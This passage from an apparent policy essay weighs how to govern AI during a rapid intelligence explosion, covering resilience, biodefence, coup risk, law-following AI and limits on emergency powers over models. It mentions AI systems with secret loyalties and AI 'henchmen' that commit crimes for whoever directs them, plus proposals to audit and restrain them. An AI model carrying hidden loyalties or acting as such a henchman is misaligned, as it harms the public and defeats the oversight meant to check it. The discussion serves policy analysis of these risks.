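Narayanan and Kapoor distrust restrictions for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce, because such AI gets cheaper to build, and creates single points of failure. If defenders have prepared only for a world in which nobody dangerous has the technology, one leak can undo the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Measures to strengthen it include better computer security, incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and competition among AI suppliers.

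Resilience is useful under almost any forecast. A hospital with secure computers is better off whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. Resilience also does not require an official with the power to decide who may build AI.

How well defence works in a fast takeoff depends on the threat. Chan and colleagues expect that in computer security, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. So defences that need factories have to exist before the explosion starts. Governments could help by funding medical countermeasures now, or by reserving computing power for safety research.

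A society that can withstand criminals may still be vulnerable to its own government. To reduce that risk, Forethought's coup report recommends rules against using AI to seize power, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and shared access to the best AI so that no small group has it to itself. Chan and colleagues propose that governments buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and give citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI.

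Timely access is a demanding requirement during an explosion, when a court whose AI was three months behind the executive's would be at as large a disadvantage as a developer three months behind its rival. The legislature and the courts would also need chips that the executive couldn't switch off. A legislature's auditors could use a dangerous model in a secure building, much as some legislators now read classified documents, so it wouldn't have to be released to everyone. Each additional group with access would still add some risk of a leak or theft.

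Another safeguard would be to build the limits into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Christoph Winter and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the person directing them gives the order. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes for that person without a human accomplice's fear of prison. Refusals would happen as fast as the AI works, which is faster than any inspector could act. They would restrain presidents and chief executives alike.

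But the law permits many ways of concentrating power, such as buying competitors, and a ruler with a loyal legislature can change the law. The safeguard also works only in models that have it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but it covers only the company's general-access models. If a developer can build specialised models under other rules, an inspector needs to see those models too.

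### When the check becomes the danger

Central control and dispersed power protect against different risks. If five developers are racing, each has a reason to skip a safety test that would delay it by a month. An authority that can stop all five removes that reason, but it can also stop only four. If it halted four for three months, the fifth would gain a three-month lead, and the official who ordered the halt would probably also be that company's most important ally.

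Dispersing AI among many developers avoids that outcome, but it makes a slowdown harder to agree on and gives more people a chance to misuse the technology or lose control of it. How one weighs these dangers depends partly on how fast one expects AI to improve. If progress stays near today's pace, competitors remain close, courts have time to act, and there is little reason to give anyone emergency powers over AI research. In a rapid intelligence explosion, the leader may pull far ahead even if AI starts out dispersed, and a government that can't stop the leader may soon have to accept whatever it demands.

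Part of the conflict comes from giving too many powers to the same people. An agency could have the power to halt AI research but no right to run the models, and the officials who use the models could have no say over whose research it halts. Thresholds based on capability or computing power, set in advance and applied to every developer, would leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions. They would also apply to a government's own project, which officials are likely to ask to exempt first.

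The Center for American Progress suggests giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. This suits an intelligence explosion because officials can stop a dangerous system in a day, and the courts and Congress, which are slower, can then decide whether they were right. A restriction that expires automatically also requires the government to justify any extension, whereas the June restrictions left companies waiting for permission.

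Two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were early attempts to address some of these problems. Disclosure and review will work only if judges and legislators can understand the evidence, and by then they may need their own AI to do so. A time limit restrains a president only if the people and automated systems that carry out orders would stop when a court told them to.
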